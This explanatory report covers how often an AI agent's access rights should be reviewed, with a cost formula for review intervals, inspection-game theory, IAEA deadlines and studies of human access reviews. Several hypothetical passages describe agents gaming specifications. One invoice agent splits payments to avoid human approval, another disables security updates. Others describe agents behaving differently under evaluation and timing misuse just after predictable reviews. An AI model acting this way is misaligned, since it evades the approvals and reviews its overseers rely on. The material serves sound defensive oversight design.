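# How Often a Deployed AI Agent's Authority Should Be Re-justified

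## What it means to re-justify an agent's authority

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as opening a file, sending a message or moving money. To do this it needs authority, meaning access to particular files, accounts or machines. An organisation usually grants this access once, when it deploys the agent. Re-justification is a new decision, based on current evidence, that the agent should keep its access. How often to make that decision is a question for identity and access management, the branch of computer security that deals with who may use what. The field was first developed for human employees and later extended to ordinary software.

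The original grounds for an agent's authority can lapse when the task ends, when someone swaps the model inside the agent, or when the agent turns out to be less competent than its owners assumed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five foreign partner agencies, describes an invented but plausible case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. The access was too broad from the first day, but no scheduled date or event prompted the company to review it.

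### How an agent holds authority

An agent in a company's accounts department might read incoming invoices, email suppliers about errors, edit the ledger and pay invoices up to a limit, say $5,000. The agent has an account in the company's systems, which store its permissions and log its actions under that account. A permission is a rule about what an account may do, such as post to the ledger. The agent's software sends a credential with a request to show that the request comes from the account. The credential is typically a key or token, a long string of characters that works much like a password. A grant is one permission held by one agent, so the invoice agent has four.

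An agent's grants are separate from its capabilities. The model inside the invoice agent could compose a payment order for a million dollars, but the payment system would reject it. The agent might also have permission to edit a ledger but do it badly. Revoking a grant leaves the model's capabilities unchanged, and improving the model adds no permissions.

Still, an agent's abilities affect how much it can do with the permissions it has been granted. The six agencies describe an agent that has write access to the whole file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that too. Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance*, an opinion piece in the trade press, adds that a model update or a new tool can widen what an agent is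 able to do while its access profile stays the same.

Many agents do not have their own accounts. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Of these, 36% said their agents had dedicated identities, 43% that agents used shared service accounts and 31% that agents worked under a human user's identity. Respondents could report more than one arrangement. If the invoice agent works through the finance manager's account, a later reviewer will see that the finance manager has the right to make payments and will properly confirm it, without deciding whether the agent should have that right.

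### Three schedules

Periodic recertification, also called an access review, checks grants on a fixed schedule. Every quarter, for example, a system sends a list of all grants to the people responsible, usually line managers or the owners of each application, who mark each grant as one to keep or remove. The time between one decision and the next is the review interval. During that interval the agent has standing access, meaning its grants stay usable until someone removes them. If a manager ignores the list, access normally continues. A company can instead set the review to remove any grant that nobody confirms, but then supplier payments may stop because a reviewer is on holiday.

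With just-in-time elevation, the check starts when a task needs extra access. For most of the day, the invoice agent would have no right to pay anyone. When it reached an invoice that was due, it would request the right to pay that supplier that amount, and would lose the right once the payment had gone through. A person, a fixed rule or an automated reviewer (software, often another language model) may decide on the request. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't get the right and the invoice waits. That default protects the money but delays the work, and it puts some pressure on whoever has to answer. Fisher and Galluzzo, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn in *Back to the Future* that agents which ask too often train people to click "allow" by reflex.

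A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, which may be minutes or months, unless the agent's software renews it. Expiry triggers the check, and a program nearly always makes the decision. An issuing server confirms that the request comes from the right account and that nobody has disabled the account, then sends a new credential. If the server doesn't respond, or the agent's software doesn't request renewal, the old credential expires and the agent is locked out. Renewal normally succeeds without anyone seeing it, so an agent whose token lasts one hour can keep the same grant for years.

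A fourth kind of check can be mistaken for re-justification. The six agencies recommend that a central policy service approve each of an agent's requests as it arrives. This guards against what they call a stale "allow" decision, where software keeps relying on a permission check made at start-up after circumstances have changed. But the service only compares each request with the current rules, so if those rules still include a payment right that the agent should have lost in March, the payment goes through.

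### Identity, need and fitness

A check can establish that the holder of a grant is who it claims to be (identity), that it still needs the access (need), or that it can still be trusted with the access (fitness). The evidence for each comes from a different source, so passing one check is poor evidence that the holder would pass the other two.

Renewing a token is a check on the agent's identity, and it can be a weak one. NIST notes that static keys and bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, "do not prove identity", so a thief with a copy looks exactly like the agent. Renewal establishes identity only if it depends on something the thief cannot copy along with the token, such as a private key that stays on the agent's own machine. NIST mentions one protocol that works this way, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The six agencies go further and want agents to supply cryptographic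 evidence that they are running the expected, unmodified code. None of these checks shows whether the company still wants the agent to pay suppliers.

Someone who knows the work has to confirm that the agent still needs its authority. The head of accounts, for example, can sign off that her team still uses the agent for payments. But she can't tell from a list of permissions whether the newest model misreads foreign invoices, or whether a copy of the token is in use elsewhere.

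Checking the agent's fitness requires tests or records of its behaviour. The company could run the agent on a few hundred old invoices whose correct entries it already knows, or count how often staff have had to correct the agent's postings this month. Even a perfect score would not show that the agent still has invoices to process. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so records from real work probably deserve more weight than a test the agent could recognise as one.

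The three are not entirely separate. If cryptographic evidence shows that today's agent runs the same code and model that passed last month's tests, those results carry over to some extent, as long as the invoices are still of the same kind. This stronger kind of identity evidence can therefore support an earlier finding of fitness, though it cannot establish fitness on its own. Whether an agent can drift (change in competence or goals after receiving its authority) even without a new model has to be tested by experiment.

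Each of the invoice agent's four grants could cease to be justified in its own way:

- Reading invoices: the company sells a subsidiary, but the subsidiary's old invoices, bank details included, stay in a folder the agent can open. The agent is genuine and works well. It has no further need of the folder.
- Emailing suppliers: someone finds the mailbox token in a log file, one of the places where, according to NIST, such tokens often lie unprotected. Suppliers now get messages from the usual address about a change of bank account, and the sender is not the agent.
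- Editing the ledger: the agent's vendor replaces the model, and the new version enters credit notes as if they were bills. Identity and need are as before, but the agent is no longer competent.
- Paying up to the limit: a manager instructs the agent to cut late payments, and it starts splitting $8,000 invoices into two payments of $4,000 so as not to wait for human approval. The agencies call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the letter of a goal against its intention. In their own example, an agent with orders to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

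No single schedule handles all four cases. A quarterly review should catch the subsidiary's folder if the manager reads the list carefully. A one-hour token would limit the thief to an hour if he could not renew it. Neither would reveal the credit notes. A person reviewing payments one at a time might approve both halves of the split invoice, because each is under the limit, unless the request showed what else the agent had paid that supplier that week.

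### How organisations govern agents now

Survey evidence from 2026 is plentiful, but it is self-reported, and security vendors paid for most of it. The most direct figures on how long agent credentials last come from Baron's survey. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded the survey and helped write it. Baron asked how often organisations rotate their agents' credentials (replace the old secret with a new one).

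| How often organisations rotate agent credentials | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Continuously or at each use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Respondent unsure | 33% |

A little over a third of respondents replace credentials at least weekly, and about as many could not give a figure, some perhaps because their jobs would not require them to know. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, summarised in the identity vendor Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), 44% relied on static keys for their agents. Rotation figures also don't measure how often companies re-justify an agent's authority. A company that changes the invoice agent's key every night shortens the useful life of a stolen key, but it has not reconsidered whether the agent should be paying invoices.

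Figures on reviews of the grants themselves are harder to reconcile. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence, as TechInformed reported. Of these, 38% gave new agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, while 33% gave only the access the task required. Yet 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. In Baron's survey, by contrast, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations conduct permission reviews, but these could be weekly or annual. Only 21% in that survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. This last figure seems the most worrying, because an agent whose work has ended is the clearest case of one that no longer needs its access.

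Official papers have so far concentrated on who an agent is and what it may do. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper for a possible project on this, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until April. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations might identify agents, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also asked how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. None of their questions concerns how often someone should review an agent's authority. The closest is whether authorisation policies can change dynamically when an agent's context changes, for example when it gains a new tool, which requires someone or something to have detected the change. The paper drew over 600 formal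 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026). NIST has since released a summary of the responses and is still taking comments.

The six agencies come closer to a schedule. They want just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and credentials that expire when the job is complete instead of long-lived secrets. They recommend regular audits of identity and privilege changes but don't specify an interval. They also recommend comparing the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, which is a check of fitness. Until standards mature, they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers would be hard to describe that way.

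A company with an invoice agent therefore has official support for rechecking the agent's authority but almost no guidance on when to do it. More frequent checks shorten the time a lapsed grant stays usable, but they take up people's attention, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little no matter how often the checks happen. For each of the four grants, the company needs to know which schedule would uncover a lapse before it did serious damage, and whether anyone could keep to that schedule while still looking properly at each case.

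## How the best review interval can be calculated

If a company can put a price on reviewers' time and on the harm that lapsed grants do, it can calculate the review interval at which the two cost least in total. The calculation needs four numbers:

- c, the cost of one review of one grant, which is mostly the reviewer's time
- r, the number of times a year that a grant goes bad, meaning that it stops being justified (0.2 would be once in five years on average)
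- h, the harm that a bad grant does per year for as long as it stays in place
- p, the catch rate, or the probability that one review removes a grant that should be removed

The unknown is T, the review interval in years.

### Deriving the formula

A grant is as likely to go bad on one day as on another, so on average the next review is half an interval away, or T/2. That review removes the bad grant with probability p. If the reviewer misses it, the grant stays for another full interval. Someone who succeeds with probability p at each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average. All but the last of these fail, and each failure adds T to the wait. This gives

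mean time to discovery = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With quarterly reviews, a perfect reviewer finds a bad grant after about one and a half months on average. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching it at each review takes about four and a half months.

A company that reviews every T years carries out 1/T reviews a year, at a cost of c/T. Grants go bad r times a year, and each bad grant costs h multiplied by the mean time to discovery. Adding the two gives

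yearly cost = c/T + r h T(1/p − 1/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, which is −c/T² + r h (1/p − 1/2), equals zero. Solving for T gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √( c / ( r h (1/p − 1/2) ) )

At the best review interval, T*, a company spends as much on reviews as it loses through undetected bad grants. If it spends far more on reviews than it loses this way, it is reviewing too often.

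### The invoice agent's payment right

Suppose that reviewing the invoice agent's right to pay suppliers costs $5, that the right stops being justified once in five years (r = 0.2), and that leaving an unjustified right in place costs $10,000 a year. These figures are illustrative. A company would need its own estimates, especially of r, which depends on how fast agents change.

| Catch rate | Cheapest interval | Mean time to discovery | Yearly cost |
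|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 days | 13 days | $141 |
| 0.5 | 15 days | 22 days | $245 |
| 0.05 | 4 days | 81 days | $883 |

With a catch rate of 0.05, the company should review the grant 88 times a year, and a bad grant would still last almost three months. It would do better to improve the review. At the cheapest interval, the yearly cost is 2√(c r h (1/p − 1/2)), so a more expensive review (a higher c) can be offset by a higher catch rate p. Raising the catch rate from 0.05 to 0.5 makes (1/p − 1/2) 13 times smaller, so the company could pay up to $65 for the better review, instead of $5, without increasing its yearly cost.

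The interval doesn't have to be exact. Reviewing twice or half as often as the optimum raises the yearly cost by only 25%. Because the optimal interval depends on the square root of h, a company that misjudges h by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of h is often enough. Quarterly reviews are further from the optimum, and would cost about $270 a year with a perfect reviewer and $770 with a catch rate of one half.

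The formula assumes that the grant is good most of the time, which is false if reviews are both rare and poor. With quarterly reviews and a catch rate of 0.05, a bad grant would last nearly five years, about as long as a good one takes to go bad, and the formula would overstate the loss by a factor of about two. The formula also ignores false alarms, where a reviewer removes a grant the agent still needs. *Imperfect Inspection Games over Time* includes such errors in a more elaborate model, but adding their expected cost to c is enough here. If 2% of reviews wrongly stopped supplier payments and each stoppage cost $500, the effective cost of a review would be $15, and the best interval for a perfect reviewer would lengthen from 26 days to 45.

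Engineers have long faced the same trade-off with equipment that can fail silently, such as a backup generator. The usual starting point is *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* calls their work classical. If r is constant, the best intervals are equal, but many machines fail more often as they age, and the best intervals then get shorter. The exact dates are hard to compute. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains that the original method requires changing the date of the first check and repeating the calculation until the schedule is accurate enough.

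A later paper, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplifies the calculation by treating checks as so frequent that they form a continuous rate. It gives an explicit answer when the loss is proportional to how long a failure goes undetected, as it is here. It also derives a schedule that limits the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown, which is nearly the situation of a company with a new kind of agent.

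Sometimes an imperfect review isn't worth doing at all, and *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for deciding whether it is. If the company planned to retire the invoice agent after a year, for example, never reviewing the payment right would cost it about $940 on the figures above, only slightly more than the $883 for reviews that catch one bad grant in 20.

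### Repeated misses and sudden harm

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a bad grant. Suppose the first review catches half of all bad grants. If every bad grant has a 50% chance of being caught at each review, four reviews remove 94% of them. But if reviewers always recognise one half, such as access for an agent that no longer exists, and never recognise the other, the first review removes 50% and the next three remove none of the rest. More frequent review does not help remove the unrecognised half, so the company should set its interval for the recognised half alone. The best interval is then 37 days, compared with 15 days if misses are independent.

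Repeated misses seem likely in access reviews because the reviewer often looks at the same evidence each time. The head of accounts can read the list of permissions every week without learning that the agent enters credit notes as bills. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022), a mathematical paper on costly inspections that can miss a fault, describes a similar example in which headquarters reboots a remote device to test it, and the reboot succeeds even though a component is faulty. A second reboot might well succeed too. A different test helps, such as running the agent on old invoices. A company could find out whether its misses repeat by planting grants that it knows to be bad and checking whether reviewers find in the second round what they missed in the first.

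The formula also assumes that harm builds up day by day. This suits ledger errors but not theft, where one transfer can do all the damage. If a bad grant causes a loss H immediately, the yearly cost becomes c/T + rH, and the second term doesn't depend on T. A later review could at most prevent a second loss, so preventing the first requires a check before the action, such as approval of the individual payment.

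If time L passes between the grant going bad and the harmful action, a scheduled review may fall in between. When L is shorter than T, the chance that a review stops the action is pL/T. A monthly review would have at most a 1 in 720 chance of stopping a thief who needs one hour to use a stolen payment right.

### When the holder can foresee the date

A dishonest employee can choose when to begin misusing access, and so might an agent pursuing a goal that its owners would reject. If the review dates are fixed and known, the best moment to begin is just after a review. The first chance of discovery is then a full interval T away, instead of the average of half an interval for a problem that starts at a random time, such as a folder becoming unnecessary. The mean time to discovery rises from T(1/p − 1/2) to T/p. For the invoice agent with a perfect reviewer, the best interval falls from 26 days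 to 18 and the yearly cost rises from $141 to $200. Discovery can take even longer if the holder can stop and hide the traces before each review, because the catch rate p may then be close to zero.

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and who plans around the inspections. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher (1962) and Kuhn (1963) introduced such games to analyse arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's version, in which the inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods while the other side counts them. Similarly, if a company announced two spot checks a year, anyone who had seen both could break the rules without fear of a third that year.

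Random timing can reduce how long misuse goes undetected. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out by how much, using a model that Diamond published in 1982. The model could be applied to a 90-day quarter that ends with an access review certain to find any misuse and has one equally reliable spot check earlier. If everyone knows that the spot check falls on day 45, a violator can start on day 0 or just after day 45 and go undetected for 45 days. In Diamond's solution, the inspector draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and checks on day 90(1 − e^−U), where e is about 2.718. The expected time to discovery is then at most 90/e, or about 33 days, whenever the violator starts. The spot check never falls after day 57, because the end-of-quarter review would find any later misuse within about 33 days.

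This gain of 12 days depends on the violator not noticing the spot check. Suppose he can see it, and it falls on day m on average. He gets m days on average if he starts at once, and 90 − m if he waits until the check is over. One of these is always at least 45, so randomness no longer helps. Avenhaus and Krieger find that fixed inspection times are optimal in the continuous-time games where the violator can react to inspections. An access review that emails the account holder would be visible in this way.

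A company can also review at regular intervals and keep only the starting date secret. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) discusses a game called FlipIt, in which an attacker and a defender secretly take control of the same resource from each other, as when a thief steals a key and the owner replaces it. If neither side can see the other's moves, moving at regular intervals from a random starting date is the best response to an opponent who does the same. For access reviews, a secret starting date would bring the average wait for the next review back to T/2, at least until the holder learned one of the review dates.

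Field evidence suggests that the predictability of inspections matters. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Chilean street markets during September, when selling hake, an overfished species, is illegal. Government inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 am, and others unpredictably. The researchers also varied the frequency of visits between once and twice a week. People posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake, including fish hidden from view.

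Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of hake by about 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no visits. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weekly visits reduced it by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, but the standard errors were about 9 points, so that difference could be chance. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak suggest that frequent visits taught vendors the inspectors' weaknesses faster. Many vendors put fresh hake on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were more lenient with "frozen" fish. Hidden hake was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule. In the formula, p fell as T became shorter, which cancelled some or all of the benefit of extra reviews.

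Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found a related pattern in US nursing homes, where inspectors arrive unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patient survival fell and rose with that effort.

Fixed dates still have advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about outside assessments of AI developers, notes that periodic assessments are easier to plan and let evaluators compare findings over time. Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* uses a theoretical model to show that predictable inspections are optimal if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are optimal if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Paying invoices correctly is closer to preventing breakdowns, which suggests random reviews.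 But keeping the date secret doesn't help with unplanned lapses, such as the forgotten folder.

### Detection deadlines for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. The danger is sudden but needs preparation, because a state that diverts plutonium or uranium still needs time to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates this conversion time for each kind of material, then sets target detection times, called timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

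| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Under the glossary, the IAEA can set longer goals for states where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Detection times should generally be close to conversion times, but for metal, a state could finish the conversion about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Conversion time excludes transport and weapon assembly, so some margin may remain, but the one-month goal looks like a compromise with what inspectors can manage.

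This method sets T from L, the time a violator needs, so it doesn't require an estimate of r, the rate at which states cheat, which would be hard to obtain. It still requires a catch rate, which the IAEA specifies separately, using detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low") to plan how much material to sample. The IAEA's 2022 glossary also distinguishes abrupt diversion, where a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, where it takes small amounts over time. Interim inspections can reveal abrupt diversion, but protracted diversion may show up only when inspectors balance the accounts for a whole period. The invoice agent's split payments are a small-scale version of protracted diversion.

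A company could set deadlines for its invoice agent in the same way. If the company can correct ledger errors cheaply until it closes the books each month, it should test the agent's entries at least once before every closing. A thief can exploit the agent's permission to make payments in a matter of minutes, so no realistic review interval would be short enough, and the company needs a check before each payment.

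A deadline is useful only if the inspection takes place. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had lost access to the stock during the military attacks in June and, as of 12 November, had been unable to verify it for five months. The IAEA could only report that verification was long overdue. A company, by contrast, can set an AI agent's authority to expire if it isn't reviewed on time.

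## Periodic review: a company's quarterly check of 71,464 permissions

In a recertification campaign, software first copies the current accounts and permissions from each application and matches the accounts to personnel records, so that reviewers see a name and job title instead of an account number. Reviewers then mark each permission "keep" or "remove". Administrators take away the permissions marked "remove", and the company files the decisions for its auditors.

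A bad permission can survive at any of these steps. If the snapshot leaves out an application, nobody reviews the permissions in it. A permission granted the day after the snapshot isn't reviewed until the next campaign. A decision to remove a permission has no effect until an administrator acts on it.

### How often the rules require a review

Companies that handle payment-card data must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a questionnaire for checking compliance, lists two review rules that became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Companies must review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months. They must also review application and system accounts periodically, at an interval each company sets through a "targeted risk analysis". In both cases, management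 must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate.

An AI agent with its own account would most naturally fall under the rule for application and system accounts. A card processor could then review its invoice agent every month or every two years, as long as it could show an assessor the analysis behind its choice. That analysis could center on the formula for the cheapest interval. If the agent used the finance manager's account, the six-month rule would apply. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* applies the standard's least-privilege requirement to AI systems, which should have only the access they need to operate.

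A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) requires financial firms in the EU to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Firms must also withdraw access "without undue delay" when someone leaves or no longer needs it. PCI DSS requires companies to revoke a departing user's access immediately and to disable user accounts that have gone unused for 90 days. Under both sets of rules, the periodic review is therefore a second check for access that should already have been removed.

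These rules set how often a review happens, but not the minimum share of unjustified permissions it must catch. A PCI assessor reads the policy, interviews staff and examines the documented results, so a review in which everyone clicked "keep" without reading might well pass. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, plan for a stated probability of detection as well as a deadline.

Auditors have recently found that US government agencies fall short even in holding the reviews. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers 24 major systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The accounting firm that conducted it found that several systems and applications had insufficient procedures for reviewing access, and repeated a recommendation from earlier years. It also found many accounts still open after their users had left.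 The auditors acknowledged that reviews "can be labor intensive" and often need help from outside the IT department. The department rejected the recommendations, arguing that its other controls already reduced the risk. The auditors replied that they had found faults in several of those controls too.

US Customs and Border Protection could not identify every privileged account on its network or verify that the required reviews had taken place. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control*, reports that the agency had not promptly disabled 20% of the sampled employee accounts after their users left. Among employees who had changed positions within the agency, 17% kept access they no longer needed. A periodic review should catch this second group in particular, because they still work at the agency and their accounts look normal.

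The same auditors found that all of the agency's roughly 76,000 network users could reach a highly privileged service account, a type of account used by software. Any of them could have changed passwords or security settings. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, the agency blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes to access over time, among other problems. It has since revoked the excessive privileges the auditors identified. FedScoop also reported that auditors found the Small Business Administration lacked annual access reviews.

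### What 855 reviewers decided

Few researchers have studied what happens when a company holds its reviews. The most detailed figures come from Groll's dissertation, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (2025), which reprints a study he published with three colleagues in 2021. They obtained the records of one quarterly campaign at a European company that has more than 15,000 employees and must hold such reviews under compliance rules. The campaign covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 different permissions in 13 applications. The 855 reviewers shared the work of deciding whether each employee should keep each permission under review.

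| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |
| Total | 71,464 | 100% |

The average reviewer had 84 decisions to make and marked about one permission for removal. Reviewers left almost four times as many permissions undecided as they removed. Groll and his colleagues consider that many undecided permissions normal for a campaign this large, since some reviewers fall ill and others run into technical problems.

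The company wanted to know whether its reviewers were being careful enough. Checking 67,116 "keep" decisions by hand would have meant repeating the campaign, so the researchers adapted a method from crowd labelling to pick out the suspicious ones. In crowd labelling, many people each sort part of a large collection, such as photographs of galaxies, and nobody knows the right answers in advance.

The method uses each reviewer's decisions to check everyone else's. The researchers trained a small statistical model on each reviewer's decisions to predict "keep" or "remove" from attributes of the employee and the permission. One manager's model can then predict what that manager would have decided about an employee in another department. To test a real decision, the researchers took a vote among the models trained on all the other reviewers' decisions.

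At first, the vote almost always came out as "keep". Most of the training decisions were "keep", so a model with no relevant experience tended to guess that answer. For example, a model of someone who had reviewed only marketing staff would vote on a software developer's access to an unfamiliar application. Other models had learned from only one or two decisions. The researchers therefore weighted each vote by the model's experience, which they measured by how often the attributes of the case appeared in that reviewer's own decisions. The quality score of a "keep" decision is

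score = total weight of the models that vote "keep" / total weight of all the models

The researchers counted a decision as suspicious if its score fell below 0.6. For instance, if the models had a combined weight of 10 and those voting "keep" accounted for 5.5 of that, the score would be 0.55 and the decision would need a second look.

They tested this on one large application, where reviewers had made 34,744 "keep" and 383 "remove" decisions and left 1,054 cases undecided. The method flagged 33 of the "keep" decisions. The researchers reviewed these with experts from the company and from a firm that sells access-review software, and found that 30 were wrong.

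Four of the flagged decisions concerned two employees who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal, but the company had assigned these four to a system administrator for review, who hadn't heard that the employees were gone and kept them all. The company's experts found this case especially useful because it revealed a fault in how the company passed on information, which would have caused the same mistake in the next campaign. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

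The researchers found only 30 errors among 34,744 decisions, but they may have missed others. They chose a strict threshold to keep the list short enough to check by hand, and a looser one would have flagged more decisions. The method also relies on disagreement between reviewers, so it can flag a permission that one reviewer kept when others would have removed it in similar cases. It would probably miss a permission that everybody has and nobody questions, like the service account at Customs and Border Protection.

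### Estimating the catch rate

Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many of the 71,464 permissions should have been removed, which nobody measured at the company. The nearest substitute is a survey in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024). Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten access management specialists, most of them consultants, what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

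If 22.8% of the company's permissions were bad and the reviewers removed 1.2%, all of them bad, then

catch rate = 1.2 / 22.8 ≈ 5%

With a review every three months, the mean time to discovery would then be 3 × (22.8/1.2 − 1/2), or about 55 months.

This estimate combines figures from different organisations, and the company may have had far fewer bad permissions than the specialists' average. It already reviewed access every quarter, which is more often than most rules require. Groll and his colleagues thought that most of the permissions were correct, and were not surprised that reviewers kept so many. The specialists were also estimating from experience, and they may have counted access that a manager would defend as occasionally useful. The answer changes greatly with the assumed share of bad permissions:

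| Share of permissions that were bad | Implied catch rate | Mean time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | 5% | 55 months |
| 10% | 12% | 24 months |
| 5% | 24% | 11 months |
| 2% | 60% | 3.5 months |

The company's records give only an upper limit on the share of bad permissions that reviewers caught. In the application that the researchers tested, reviewers removed 383 permissions and wrongly kept at least 30, so they caught at most 383 out of 413, or 93%. The true rate could be as low as a few per cent, though 5% seems too pessimistic for a company that reviews so regularly. But even if only one permission in 20 was bad, reviewers missed three-quarters of the bad ones.

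The number of removals is a poor measure of the catch rate, even over several years. Suppose that 1,000 grants go bad every quarter and that only reviews remove them. If reviewers catch half of the bad grants each time, the backlog levels off at 2,000 before each review, and each review removes 1,000. If they catch 5%, the backlog levels off at 20,000, and each review still removes 1,000.

This is a problem for a common way of choosing the review interval. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, advises companies to review more often when reviews lead to many significant removals, and less often when they lead to few. He also warns that a very low removal rate could mean either extremely good controls or tired reviewers. If the reviewers are tired, his rule would lengthen the interval while bad grants accumulated.

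A company could settle the matter by picking 200 "keep" decisions at random and having someone investigate each one, by asking the employee and checking when they last used the permission. About 44 of the 200 should turn out to be wrong if 22.8% of permissions had been bad before the campaign, but only one or two if 2% had been. This would take perhaps a few days, and the company would learn more about its reviews than it would from another full campaign.

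### Reviewers who had the answers

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which permissions were excessive. They asked 102 university students in Germany, mostly with a background in business informatics and IT security, to each review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive. Each student had a one-page description of what the department's three teams did, which contained enough information to work out every correct answer.

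The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. They removed roughly 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, or about three-quarters, along with about nine of the 80 permissions that people needed. If each quarterly review caught three-quarters of excessive permissions, an excessive permission would last about two and a half months on average, compared with 55 months if each review caught 5%.

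The clearest difference between the European company's reviewers and the students is that the reviewers were much less willing to take access away. Volume alone doesn't explain why they removed so little, because they had 84 decisions each on average, about half as many as the students, although some managers surely had far more. The students removed more than a tenth of the permissions that were needed. At that rate, the company's reviewers would have removed over 8,000 permissions even if all 71,464 had been justified, but they removed only 887. They may have known their staff very well, but the administrator who kept access for two people who had already left suggests that many did not.

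Real reviewers have good reasons to keep access when in doubt. Baumer and colleagues point out that when a manager wrongly removes a permission, someone soon can't do their work and complains, and the manager is clearly to blame. Probably nobody notices if she wrongly keeps one, and she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it in earlier campaigns. Removing a permission also goes against the interests of a real person, often a colleague. None of this applied to the students, yet they still kept slightly more permissions than they should have. The researchers suggest that people tend to favour whatever is already in place.

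Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to decide. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and identified five sources of difficulty: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. An employee covering for someone on leave, for example, may need access that looks wrong for her job. They concluded that a reviewer has to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the company's access policy. A line showing a name and a permission provides very little of this information.

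They designed a new review interface around this information and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants. The interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it made decisions more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another. The time saved is still worth having, but the company would need some other way to raise its catch rate.

Pressuring reviewers can make them comply without thinking. One specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had required reviewers to write a note for each permission, and one reviewer filled every field with question marks. Another specialist said that some colleagues set up email filters for the reminders and never looked at them again. More frequent review campaigns might make this worse and so lower the catch rate, as more frequent inspections may have done in the Chilean fish markets.

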